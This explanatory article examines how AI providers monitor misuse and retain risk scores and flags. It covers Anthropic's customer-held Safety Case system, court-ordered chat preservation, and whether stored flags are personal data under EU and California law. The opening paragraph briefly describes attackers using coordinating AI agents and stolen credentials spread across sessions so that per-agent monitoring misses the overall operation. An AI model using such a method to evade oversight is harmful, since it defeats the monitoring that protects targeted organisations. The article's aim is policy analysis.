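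Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* gives an example of what such monitoring is meant to detect. In an operation that Anthropic documented in September, attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations. One AI agent assigned tasks to others, and the attackers kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Monitoring a single agent's task would have revealed little of the overall operation.

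When the software finds a likely threat, it creates a *Safety Case*, a short report that contains no prompts or responses. The report lists details such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. A hypothetical Safety Case might read "cyber misuse, open, transcripts 1047, 2193 and 3771". The customer's security team then has seven calendar days to look up those transcripts in its own storage, decide whether the activity was legitimate and report back to Anthropic.

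Nobody could tell a bank's security trainer from a fraudster using only the fraud flag that stays on file after a deletion. The transcript numbers in a Safety Case solve this by letting someone at the bank open the three transcripts, see the staff drill and clear the trainer. This works only while the bank still has the transcripts. It has to keep them for 30 days, and it could keep flagged ones longer because it stores them itself.

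The arrangement also depends on the customer being honest and having staff to review the alerts. When credentials are stolen or an agent runs out of control, the customer is the victim and wants to know. A company set up by criminals, however, could mark every case as a false alarm. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the system to eligible organisations, and it also receives alerts of its own. An employee who both misuses the model and reviews the alerts would be harder to catch. Smaller companies may be honest but have nobody free to read transcripts within a week.

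Customers also have to check what the system covers. For example, Anthropic excludes code execution, in which Claude runs programs in a temporary container, and it can keep data from those containers for up to 30 days. It warns customers not to rely on the API to block excluded features. A developer who turns on code execution could therefore leave data with Anthropic while believing that everything goes to the customer's own storage. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that enables only one doesn't get the whole arrangement.

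### What each provider still receives

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic, or AWS or Google on their own platforms | Customer's infrastructure; encrypted storage at OpenAI in development | Customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Customer-managed keys optional for eligible customers | Customer | Customer |
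| What the provider learns from monitoring | Text and all results when Anthropic holds the data | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Human review | Approved Anthropic reviewers, or AWS in its own review mode | Customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares text | Customer |
| How long the provider keeps the results | Scores up to 7 years if flagged, under Anthropic's ordinary terms | Not published | Not published |
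| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with exemptions | Small group of customers | Public beta |

The two customer-held designs differ from the 30-day rule mainly in the rows about text. Under all three, the provider learns that its software has flagged a customer, and it can store that fact after the text is gone.

Anthropic announced in September that flags would go directly to the customer, and Help Net Security reported at the time that nobody at Anthropic would read them. By November, however, Turow was telling Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, but without access to the related data. Abdullahi likewise reported that Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata" but can't access the prompts and responses.

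How much that metadata reveals depends on its fields, which Anthropic's page on API data retention does not list. An alert that Anthropic can act on must at least identify the customer, and probably includes the category and a date. The customer's reply adds the judgment of a person who has read the transcripts, which no classifier can produce. "Confirmed misuse" from a bank's own security team is a much stronger claim about someone than a severity of 2, and more damaging if wrong.

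According to the same page, Anthropic keeps a cached description of an output format for up to 24 hours after its last use, batch jobs for 29 days and one type of activity log for six years. The page gives no period for the monitoring metadata. Anthropic states separately that it retains classifier results under ZDR agreements, but gives no time limit there either. A customer could therefore delete every transcript after 30 days without knowing how long Anthropic will keep the matching alerts.

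Anthropic's promise to retain no copy of the text after the transfer may also conflict with the clause that lets it keep flagged content for up to two years. That clause applies even under ZDR, and Anthropic calls the new system a form of ZDR. Read literally, the clause would let Anthropic keep a copy of the conversations its customers most want to review themselves. It may be left over from the older arrangement, but a customer would want the contract to specify whether the clause or the promise applies.

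On Bedrock and on Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the whole data flow stays within its environment. Amazon or Google may therefore hold the derived data. Customers would have to ask that provider about the data instead, but they would have no assurance that anyone would delete it sooner.

Customer-held storage also creates a new reason to keep the derived data. Anthropic argued that it needed retention to connect activity across time and accounts. Suppose an attacker steals credentials from five companies and does a fifth of the work through each. If each company's text sits in its own storage under its own keys, a program that scans one store at a time can examine only a fifth of the attack at once. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained publicly whether its monitor can compare text from different customers, and the banks that asked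 for separate storage would presumably object if it did. Without such a comparison, the provider would have to connect the five companies through alerts and metadata, which would work only if it still had the first company's alert when the fifth company's arrived.

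## The view that the risk signals should be deleted too

The earlier views leave the provider with a record that someone was flagged, whether the text stays with the provider or the customer. Others want providers to delete that record too, because a label without its context can hurt someone more than the original words would. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, describes Anthropic's seven-year scores as "numerical outputs, not the conversations themselves". The missing conversation may have contained the context that would clear the user.

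Suppose a father asks a chatbot how to tell whether his daughter is cutting herself, and a classifier records "self-harm, severity 3" against his account. The conversation would show a worried parent, but if it were deleted and the label alone came up in a custody dispute three years later, the label would suggest he had been a danger to himself.

If someone really did ask for help with a bomb, the transcript would be far more damaging than the label "weapons". The argument concerns innocent people with bad-looking flags, and there could be many of them because misuse is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were malicious, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. These figures are invented, but they show how most of the flags in a database could be wrong even if the classifier is fairly accurate.

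Lost context is also a reason to keep the text for longer. It supports deleting the signal only if a provider shouldn't hold a judgement it can no longer check. Someone who believes this could ask Anthropic to delete each score along with the flagged text, after two years instead of seven, without demanding deletion on request.

### Why inferences might need their own protection

The best-known legal argument comes from *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019). An inference is something an organisation works out about a person, rather than something the person supplied. The paper calls inferences "economy class" personal data under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, because people have weaker rights to see, correct or erase them. The EU's top court has mostly applied data protection law to the information that goes into an assessment, and has left disputes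 about the assessment itself to other laws.

They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. A fraud flag that contributes to a ban would probably qualify. Before drawing such inferences at scale, a company would have to justify the data it uses, the relevance of the inference to its purpose, and the reliability of its methods. The person could then challenge an unreasonable result. In the father's case, the provider would have to explain why a question about his daughter is a fair basis for a self-harm label on him, and how often such labels are wrong.

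Wachter and Mittelstadt do not demand blanket deletion. They doubt that erasure alone would protect people, partly because other organisations may already have received the inference. They also note that EU regulators have listed preventing fraud and "misuse of services" among the interests that can outweigh an individual's.

Some philosophers reject special protection for inferences. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* sets out the Inference Principle, under which someone who waives privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. On that principle, a user who shares a conversation with a chatbot can't object to the risk score inferred from it. This is less clear after a deletion request, because the user has tried to withdraw the information the score came from.

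### Reuse for new purposes

A provider could also reuse a signal for a purpose the user never expected. For example, it could create a fraud score to guide account bans and later use that score to choose who sees an advertisement for a loan.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares five consumer chatbots and finds that providers reuse chats. Anthropic may use flagged conversations for safety research and to improve its safety models, even if the user has opted out of model training. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and these ads draw on past chats when personalisation and memory are both on. Neither example involves a provider selling advertising based on risk scores, so that danger is still hypothetical.

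Telling users that the purpose is safety may not reassure them. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chat data sensitive or highly sensitive, and they were no more willing to accept sharing when the stated purpose was fighting terrorism. The survey asked about chat data, though, and people might mind a stored risk score less.

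Limits on use would deal with much of this problem. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, has defended the GDPR's existing limits in negotiations over changes to the law. Its *Assessment of the first draft* argues that a vague reference to "appropriate safeguards" can't replace the test of whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose. If regulators enforced that test, they could block the loan advertisement without requiring deletion of the fraud score. Deletion appeals more to people who doubt that such rules will hold for seven years.

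### The 2025 order to keep deleted chats

Courts can override a provider's deletion schedule. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case, ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, according to Lubbe and Epstein's *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy, but the Conversations Lack Privacy* (2025). She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, MLex reported in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

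The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It also covered "Temporary Chats", which leave no entry in a user's history. Tech Policy Press' *For survivors using chatbots, delete doesn't always mean deleted* warned that this put survivors of domestic abuse at particular risk. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) said that the company stored the material separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it.

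OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, Noble (2025) called the order "badly misguided" in *Copyright Cases Should Not Threaten Chatbot Users' Privacy* and argued that ChatGPT users deserve the right to delete their data.

On 9 October the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the order. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The agreement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and OpenAI had to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. Later that month, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited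 set of user data from April to September 2025. The set probably starts in April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to delete a chat, so some chats that users deleted that month were still on its servers when the court issued the order.

The lawsuit also reached chats that belonged to people with no part in it. In December 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations, and a demand for 108 million followed within three months, according to Christakis (2026), in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

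This history is better evidence against storing text than against storing scores. The publishers were looking for copied journalism, and a fraud score would not have helped them. The history also shows a weakness in any right to delete signals, which a court could suspend too. A short retention period would protect people better, because it would limit what exists when an order arrives. A court could freeze seven years of scores at a company that keeps them that long, but only a month of scores at one that keeps them for 30 days.

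In other cases, somebody may want the label itself. Christakis describes the "reverse-prompt warrant", which police use to ask a company to identify anyone who entered a given prompt. After the first known warrant of this kind to OpenAI, Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, asked how the company would respond if the prompts concerned protest or abortion. Labels would make a similar search easier, because an employee could list every account flagged for "weapons" without opening a chat.

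Labels may also have weaker legal protection than chats. US courts have treated search queries as the "contents" of a communication (Stanford CIS, 2026), and EFF argues that police need a warrant for chats. But the provider wrote the label, so a court might not treat it as the user's communication. Legal protection also wouldn't stop a thief who stole the database from sorting the accounts by category.

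EFF expects demands for chat data to grow and wants companies to reduce how much of it police can obtain. It cites Google, which changed its systems to make it difficult or impossible to hand over location data on large numbers of people.

### Do people avoid sensitive questions?

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful activity because they fear what a record of it could lead to. In Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Jon Penney, who studies the subject, says that fear of a profile that follows people forever can have a "profound chill" on their lives. A risk score kept for seven years is fairly close to such a profile.

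The effect is real but usually small. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a news story on a sensitive topic, picked at random from a version that mentioned data tracking and one that didn't. For example, one version described new abortion bans in US states, and the other described women deleting period-tracking apps because of them. After reading a tracking story, people rated their comfort with sharing their opinion online 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds that they would comfortably search for sensitive information fell by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose something personal by 23%.

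These drops didn't clearly accumulate. People who saw more tracking stories over the six weeks were less comfortable searching than people who saw fewer, but no less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. The experiment also mostly measured how comfortable people said they were. An earlier study by Penney, summarised by Festic and colleagues, looked at behaviour and found that traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

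Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, surveyed 898 Swiss internet users and found that those who were more aware of data tracking reported holding back more online, even when they felt a strong need to search or speak. The survey can't show whether awareness of tracking caused them to hold back.

The evidence from chatbot studies is weaker and less consistent. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had some participants talk to a bot that promised to forget them and others to a bot that promised to remember. The promise to forget made people more comfortable discussing loneliness, but only if they discussed it in their first session, not after a session about hobbies. The promise was false, because the researchers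 logged every message in both groups. In *Tailored to you* (2026), giving a chatbot memory made no difference to how much people said they had disclosed, and they may have shared more personal details with a chatbot that had memory.

Many users do share private information with chatbots. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the subject, but academic work has found similar openness. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that participants gave chatbots sensitive details about their reproductive health even though they worried about surveillance and criminalisation.

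One explanation for users' candour is that they don't know what providers keep. Christakis cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of chatbot privacy risks. A risk score can't deter someone who has never heard of it, so deleting scores would probably do little to make people more candid today. That could change after one well-publicised prosecution. Meanwhile, people are creating sensitive records without knowing how long providers will keep them, which is a reason for shorter storage even if nobody is holding back.

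### What full deletion would cost

Full deletion would create a problem for safety teams because it would let an abuser start afresh. If deleting a chat also deleted its flags, someone who asked for a phishing kit every two months could delete each chat and look like a first offender every time. A ban is also a stored record, so a provider that deleted everything would no longer know whom it had banned.

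Christakis acknowledges that providers can't step in to prevent harm if they can't see a private chat. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive topics, with strict retention limits and less human review, and intends it to still allow safety monitoring.

The safety argument is strong for confirmed or repeated violations but much weaker for a single flag that nobody reviewed. It also gives little reason to keep the father's self-harm label for seven years, since he was never a threat to anyone else. No provider appears to have published how often a flag several years old helped to justify a ban, so outsiders can't tell how useful the later years of storage are.

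### Demands short of full deletion

Most critics ask for less than full deletion. The table shows how several possible demands would affect the fraud flag of 14 October 2026 in the bank email example.

| Demand | What would happen to the flag | Main cost to the safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Full deletion on request | It goes when the user deletes the chat | Offenders can erase their own history |
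| Expiry with the text | It goes by October 2028, under Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged text | No view of older patterns |
| Expiry after 90 days | It goes in January 2027 | Slow, repeated misuse is hard to see |
| Coarse labels | It becomes "violation", with no category or severity | Related flags are harder to connect |
| No reuse | It stays, for enforcement only | Almost none for enforcement |
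| Justification and challenge | It stays if the provider can defend it | Staff time, and the loss of unreliable categories |

The sooner risk signals expire, the fewer related requests the provider can see at once. With a 90-day limit, it would see at most two of the requests for a phishing kit. With a one-year limit, it would see about six, far fewer than the 42 visible over seven years but probably enough to justify a ban.

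Coarse labels help less than they seem to, because they reduce what a thief could learn but lose even more context. Replacing "self-harm" with "violation" hides a sensitive fact about the father, but it also puts him in the same category as someone who sells malware.

Digital rights groups have mostly asked for limits on chat data in general. EFF wants companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish how many requests they receive. EDRi's analysis covers the GDPR as a whole and does not specifically address chatbot scores. Christakis mentions the seven-year scores and recommends separate user controls for safety, analytics and training.

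Data protection authorities have said very little in public about stored chatbot scores. The closest comment is one Christakis attributes to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. The board noted that warning users not to share sensitive information is an incomplete response because it risks shifting responsibility onto them.

A provider could also keep different kinds of flag for different lengths of time. It could delete a self-harm flag within days, once any immediate danger had passed, and keep a record of a confirmed malware violation for several years.

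## Whether a risk signal is personal data

Most of those demands rely on data protection law, which in the EU covers only personal data. If a fraud flag is not personal data, the user has no right under the GDPR to see, correct or erase it, and the provider could keep it indefinitely. Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and a record has to satisfy every part of that definition.

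The sample record left over from the bank email is a good test, because it contains no name and nothing the user typed.

The easiest part of the definition is its ending, *natural person*, which means a living human being, as opposed to a company. The sample account belongs to a private customer, so it meets this part. The rest is harder, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled on it several times.

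### Whether a score is information about the user

In *Nowak* (C-434/16), decided in 2017, the court held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. This weakens any argument by a provider that "severity 2" is only a model's guess and so isn't information about anyone. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the institute that set it for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent him some documents but withheld his exam script, and Ireland's data protection commissioner took its side. The court held that Nowak's answers were his personal data, and so were any comments the examiner had made on them.

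The court also explained that information "relates to" a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. An examiner's comments are linked to the candidate in all three ways, because they describe the candidate's performance, are meant to evaluate it and can affect the candidate's entry to the profession.

The fraud flag fits the same description. It describes what a user asked for, the provider created it to judge the account, and it led to a warning and could contribute to a ban. A mistaken flag on the bank's security trainer relates to the trainer as much as a correct one would. Only the classifier version is doubtful, since "fraud-4.1" describes software until someone stores it in a row with an account code.

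An older case gives providers a better argument. In *YS* (C-141/12, 2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the "minute" in which a case officer had recorded their details and analysed how immigration law applied to them. The court held that the details were personal data but the legal analysis was not, since it was at most information about how the authority had applied the law. The court reasoned that the right of access exists so people can check whether data about them is accurate, and an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way.

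A severity of 2 is much more like an exam mark than a legal analysis. A classifier does apply rules to facts, as a legal analysis does. If the usage policy prohibits phishing, a provider could say that the score only records how its software applied the policy to one message. But unlike a legal analysis, the score gives no reasons. The trainer could also prove the flag wrong by producing the plan for the staff drill, whereas the court thought an applicant couldn't check a legal analysis in this way.

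*YS* may still matter for longer documents, such as an investigator's memo on whether a security tester's requests count as hacking under the usage policy. The facts about the tester are personal data, but the investigator's argument about what the policy means probably isn't.

Classifying a risk signal as personal data doesn't guarantee the user much control over it. The court said in *Nowak* that a candidate can't use the right to correct personal data to fix wrong answers after the exam.

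### Whether anyone can identify the user

The sample record refers to the user only by a code. Under the GDPR, it is still personal data if somebody can use the code to identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EU Court of Justice explained how to apply this test in *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016).

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites that logged visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were dynamic, so a visitor could have a new one for each connection, and only the visitor's internet provider knew which customer had which address at a given time. The court held that an address could be personal data even though the government didn't have all the identifying information itself, but only if the government had a realistic way of getting the rest.

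A method isn't realistic if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a working paper from the current talks on changing the GDPR, repeats this test. In Germany, a website operator could apparently report a cyberattack to the authorities, who could obtain the subscriber's name from the internet provider. If the German courts confirmed this route, the addresses were personal data for the government.

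The law firm White & Case (2026) called *Breyer* a broad interpretation that made companies treat large amounts of information as personal data. An AI provider can identify a user more directly than in *Breyer*, because its own account table links A-58213 to an email address, and often to a phone number or a payment card. Giving the table to a separate team wouldn't change this, because both teams belong to the same controller.

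The reasoning in *Breyer* applies almost directly to users who register with a false name and a disposable email address. The provider could report the fraud to the police, who could trace the phone number or the card. This is a realistic way to identify the user behind a serious fraud flag, but less obviously so for a single spam flag that nobody would report.

Deleting the conversation doesn't change this, because the account table still identifies the user. To break the link between the flag and the user, the provider would have to delete the account's entry and any backups, payment records and server logs that lead back to it, but the flag would then be useless for enforcement.

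### The same record in other hands

The provider may also give its risk signals to someone who has no account table. The court considered a similar transfer in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 4 September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had taken action over the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. It asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. Some respondents complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

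*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, summarises the ruling. The court held that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view, not Deloitte's.

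The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

Suppose a provider gives a university fraud flags so that researchers can study false positives. It first replaces every account code with a new random one, and it doesn't share the list that matches old codes to new ones. The flags are probably not personal data for the university, but they still are for the provider, which has to tell its users in advance that researchers may receive them.

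The answer changes with what each holder knows or can find out:

| Who holds the record | What else the holder has | Personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The account table | Yes |
| Contractor that reviews flags for the provider | Perhaps only the codes, but it acts on the provider's behalf | Most likely yes |
| University with newly coded flags | No account table or matching list | Probably not |
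| Second AI provider that can match the flagged phone number | Its own customer list | Yes, for the customers it recognises |
| Police investigating a fraud | Legal power to demand the user's details | Probably yes |

The *SRB* ruling also makes it easier to show that some data relates to a person. The court held that a comment expressing a personal opinion relates to its author, with no need to examine its content, purpose or effect separately. This helps with the written summaries that some providers make of conversations when they report the user's own opinion, for example that landlords deserve to lose their money. A severity of 2 is the classifier's assessment of the user, so the argument from *Nowak* is still needed to show that it relates to the user.

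The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) turned the ruling into practical advice in its draft Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation, adopted on 7 July 2026. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the EDPB asks whether information relates to a person and, if so, whether anyone can identify that person. If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous. The answer can differ between organisations.

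This is a change from the advice regulators gave in 2014. They said then that if a company kept its original records, a copy with the names removed was still personal data for everyone who received it. Under that advice, the university's flags would have been personal data for as long as the provider kept its own. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) calls the new position "relative", meaning that anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it.

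The draft is still fairly demanding. Slaughter and May (2026) found it less helpful for processors, and noted that it asks for more evidence from an organisation that relies on a legal ban on identifying people or on a recipient's supposed lack of interest in identifying them. So the university would need more evidence than a contract clause in which its researchers promise not to look anyone up. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026), and may still change the text.

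### Four versions of the record

The consumer account's score of 8 from the earlier example is personal data for the provider, for the same reasons as the single flag. So is a score of 0, because "no sign of misuse" is still an assessment of someone. This matters when a provider commits to keeping scores for every user, as Anthropic did in its older policy.

Shared accounts are more complicated because one flag can relate to two people. If a teenager uses his mother's account to ask for malware, the flag relates to him by its content, because it describes what he did, and to her by its effect, because she loses the account. The provider may not be able to identify the son, though, since the account is in her name.

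**A score under a keyed code.** The provider could replace the account code with a keyed hash,

$$c = H_k(\text{A-58213})$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $k$ is a secret key. The stored row then contains only $c$ and the score. Anyone who has both the key and the list of accounts can compute $c$ for every account until one matches, which takes an ordinary computer less than a minute for ten million accounts. The score is therefore pseudonymised, and it is personal data for the provider. It may not be for a recipient without the key, although that also depends on what the recipient could learn from the hash.

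A stricter provider could use a new key every month and destroy the old one. A user's flags from the same month would still share a code, but nobody could connect October's with December's. The provider would therefore miss the pattern when a user asks for a phishing kit every two months, because each request would appear to come from someone new.

Destroying the key might not make the data anonymous. If the row records that a warning appeared at 14:32:07 on 14 October, and a server log lists only one account that received a warning at that second, the provider can identify the user without the key. To prevent this, the provider would have to store a less exact time or delete the log.

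Suppose an insurer's 3,000 employees all use an AI model through one API account, and the provider stores a cyber misuse flag against the insurer. On its own, the flag is a record about a company, so the GDPR doesn't cover it.

Adding a code for each employee changes this. Microsoft asks its Azure customers for such codes, and the insurer has the table that matches them to names, so a flag with a code is personal data for the insurer. It is also personal data for Microsoft if Microsoft has a realistic way to get the name. A contract that entitled Microsoft to ask the insurer who was behind serious abuse would be much like the legal route in *Breyer*.

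The same question arises with Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where the insurer's security team can use the transcript numbers in a Safety Case to find the employee. An alert that gives Anthropic only the insurer's name and a harm category probably isn't personal data for Anthropic, but it would become personal data if the insurer replied with the name of the claims handler responsible.

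A flag on a company's account is also more likely to relate to a person when the company is small. If a freelance translator is the only employee of her own company, any flag on its account describes what she did. But if the flagged activity came from an AI agent that ran overnight with nobody watching, the flag describes software, and it relates to a person only if someone uses it to judge the employee who set the agent up.

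The October total of 4,112 fraud flags is an anonymous aggregate count, but totals become risky when the group is small. At a firm with four employees, a report of "one self-harm flag this month" could lead colleagues to guess who was flagged.

Subtracting one total from another can also expose someone. Suppose the provider publishes a total of 4,112 fraud flags, then deletes one closed account, recounts and publishes 4,109. Anyone who knows whose account closed now knows that it had three flags. Providers can avoid this by rounding, leaving out small groups or not revising old figures.

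### The attempt to change the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into Article 4(1), as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could identify them. The information also would not become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

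The Commission presented the new definition of personal data as following the court's case law, but the data protection authorities jointly urged lawmakers to reject it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The EDPS said the definition was out of line with the court's rulings and "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

Much of this dispute is about whoever receives the data later. Suppose an analytics firm buys coded risk scores that it can't link to anyone, then sells them to banks that can. Under the Commission's wording, the firm could argue that it had never handled personal data. The court's reasoning in *SRB* suggests that the scores would be personal data when the firm sells them, because it treats people as identifiable when a holder passes data to someone with the means to identify them.

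The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, soon abandoned the change to the definition. IAPP reported that a leaked draft dated 20 February 2026 had removed it. The Council moved the issue into a separate article on pseudonymised data, numbered Article 29a in the spring. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note the Council wrote in April, described a version of the article that called for an opinion from the EDPB. By June, the Council's draft included a paragraph on what happens when an organisation passes the data to someone who can identify the person.

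*EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that, under a revised draft of 3 September, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The draft would leave the general definition of personal data unchanged.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and renumbered the provision Article 25a. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under the provision, the same data could be personal for the controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. An AI provider's own account-linked flags would therefore remain personal data, as would the copy held by a contractor that reviews them for the provider. The university in the earlier example would have a stronger case for treating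 its flags as anonymous.

noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, opposes the change. noyb's *Digital Omnibus* attacked the original proposal as mainly a benefit for big technology companies, and CADE's *noyb publishes first analysis of the EU’s Digital Omnibus proposals* summarised the group's complaint that a "subjective" definition contradicts settled case law. That complaint goes too far if it means that data can never be personal for one organisation and not for another, because the court had accepted exactly that in *SRB* two months before the Commission made its proposal.

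noyb's objections to the Council's version are more practical. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports the concern that pseudonyms such as user IDs, tracking IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal. The Paypers describes this as a narrower definition. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments kept the existing one. Both descriptions are understandable, since a new article can reduce what the law covers in practice without changing a word of Article 4(1).

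The concern is weak for a logged-in customer whose email address the provider has on file, but much stronger for people who use a chatbot without an account. Suppose the provider stores their flags under a random ID in a browser cookie and blocks the browser after three flags. It could say it doesn't know who these people are, treat the IDs as non-personal, and refuse to show anyone their record while continuing to block them. Because the GDPR already mentions online identifiers and "singling out", these users can argue that their flags are personal data. How far that argument applies when nobody knows the person's name is still disputed, and Article 25a could give providers a new response to it.

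Some supporters of reform think the Council did too little. In June, before the final position, Barczentewicz (2026) criticised the governments in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* for moving substance out of the law and giving more power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. A small research group could reasonably share that worry, since it would prefer a clear rule to a long argument about what it could realistically find out. But clear rules are harder to write here than critics suggest, because the facts differ from one recipient to the next.

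None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November that it had not done so. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. noyb, as reported by The Paypers, says that most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser rules, the centre-left wants to keep the current ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Until the two institutions agree, the current definition and the court's interpretation of it apply.

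### California and the United Kingdom

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) expressly addresses inferences, whereas the EU court had to interpret general wording. The Act's examples of personal information include "inferences" that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. Its general definition also covers anything that a business could reasonably link, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household.

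Kevin Kiley, then a member of the state assembly, asked whether people had a right to see inferences that a business had generated itself. Bonta and Lee (2022), in *Opinion No. 20-303*, answered for the state's Attorney General that they did, unless an exception applied. One argument against disclosure was that a business produces an inference internally and doesn't collect it from anyone. Bonta and Lee replied that the right covers information collected "about" a consumer, and is not limited to information collected from them. (The CCPA's right to delete uses narrower wording.)

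They set two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from a type of information that the CCPA lists, such as account numbers or online activity. It must also use the inference to build a profile by predicting something about the person. They give the example of a shop that works out a nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it, which doesn't meet the second condition.

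An account-level risk score seems to meet both conditions. The provider computes it from online activity and uses it to estimate how likely the user is to break the rules again. Bonta and Lee write that an inference about a consumer's "propensities" becomes part of that consumer's profile. A spam label that only blocks one reply and then disappears is closer to the postal code. The sample record falls somewhere between the two, but a flag linked to a consumer's account meets the general definition even if it isn't an inference.

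Providers would probably object that showing users their scores could reveal how the detection works. Under the opinion, a business can withhold trade secrets, which may include an algorithm, but it must disclose the algorithm's individual results. It must also explain any refusal, and a blanket claim that the information is proprietary isn't enough. An Attorney General's opinion doesn't bind the courts, but they usually give it considerable weight.

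California treats the four versions of the record much as the EU does. The CCPA exempts aggregate and deidentified information, so it doesn't cover the October total. A score under a keyed code isn't deidentified while the provider can reasonably link it back to the user. The law protects consumers and households, so it doesn't cover a flag on a large company's account unless the flag points to a particular person. California amended the definition in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. This makes it harder to argue that an embedding falls outside the law just because it is a list of numbers.

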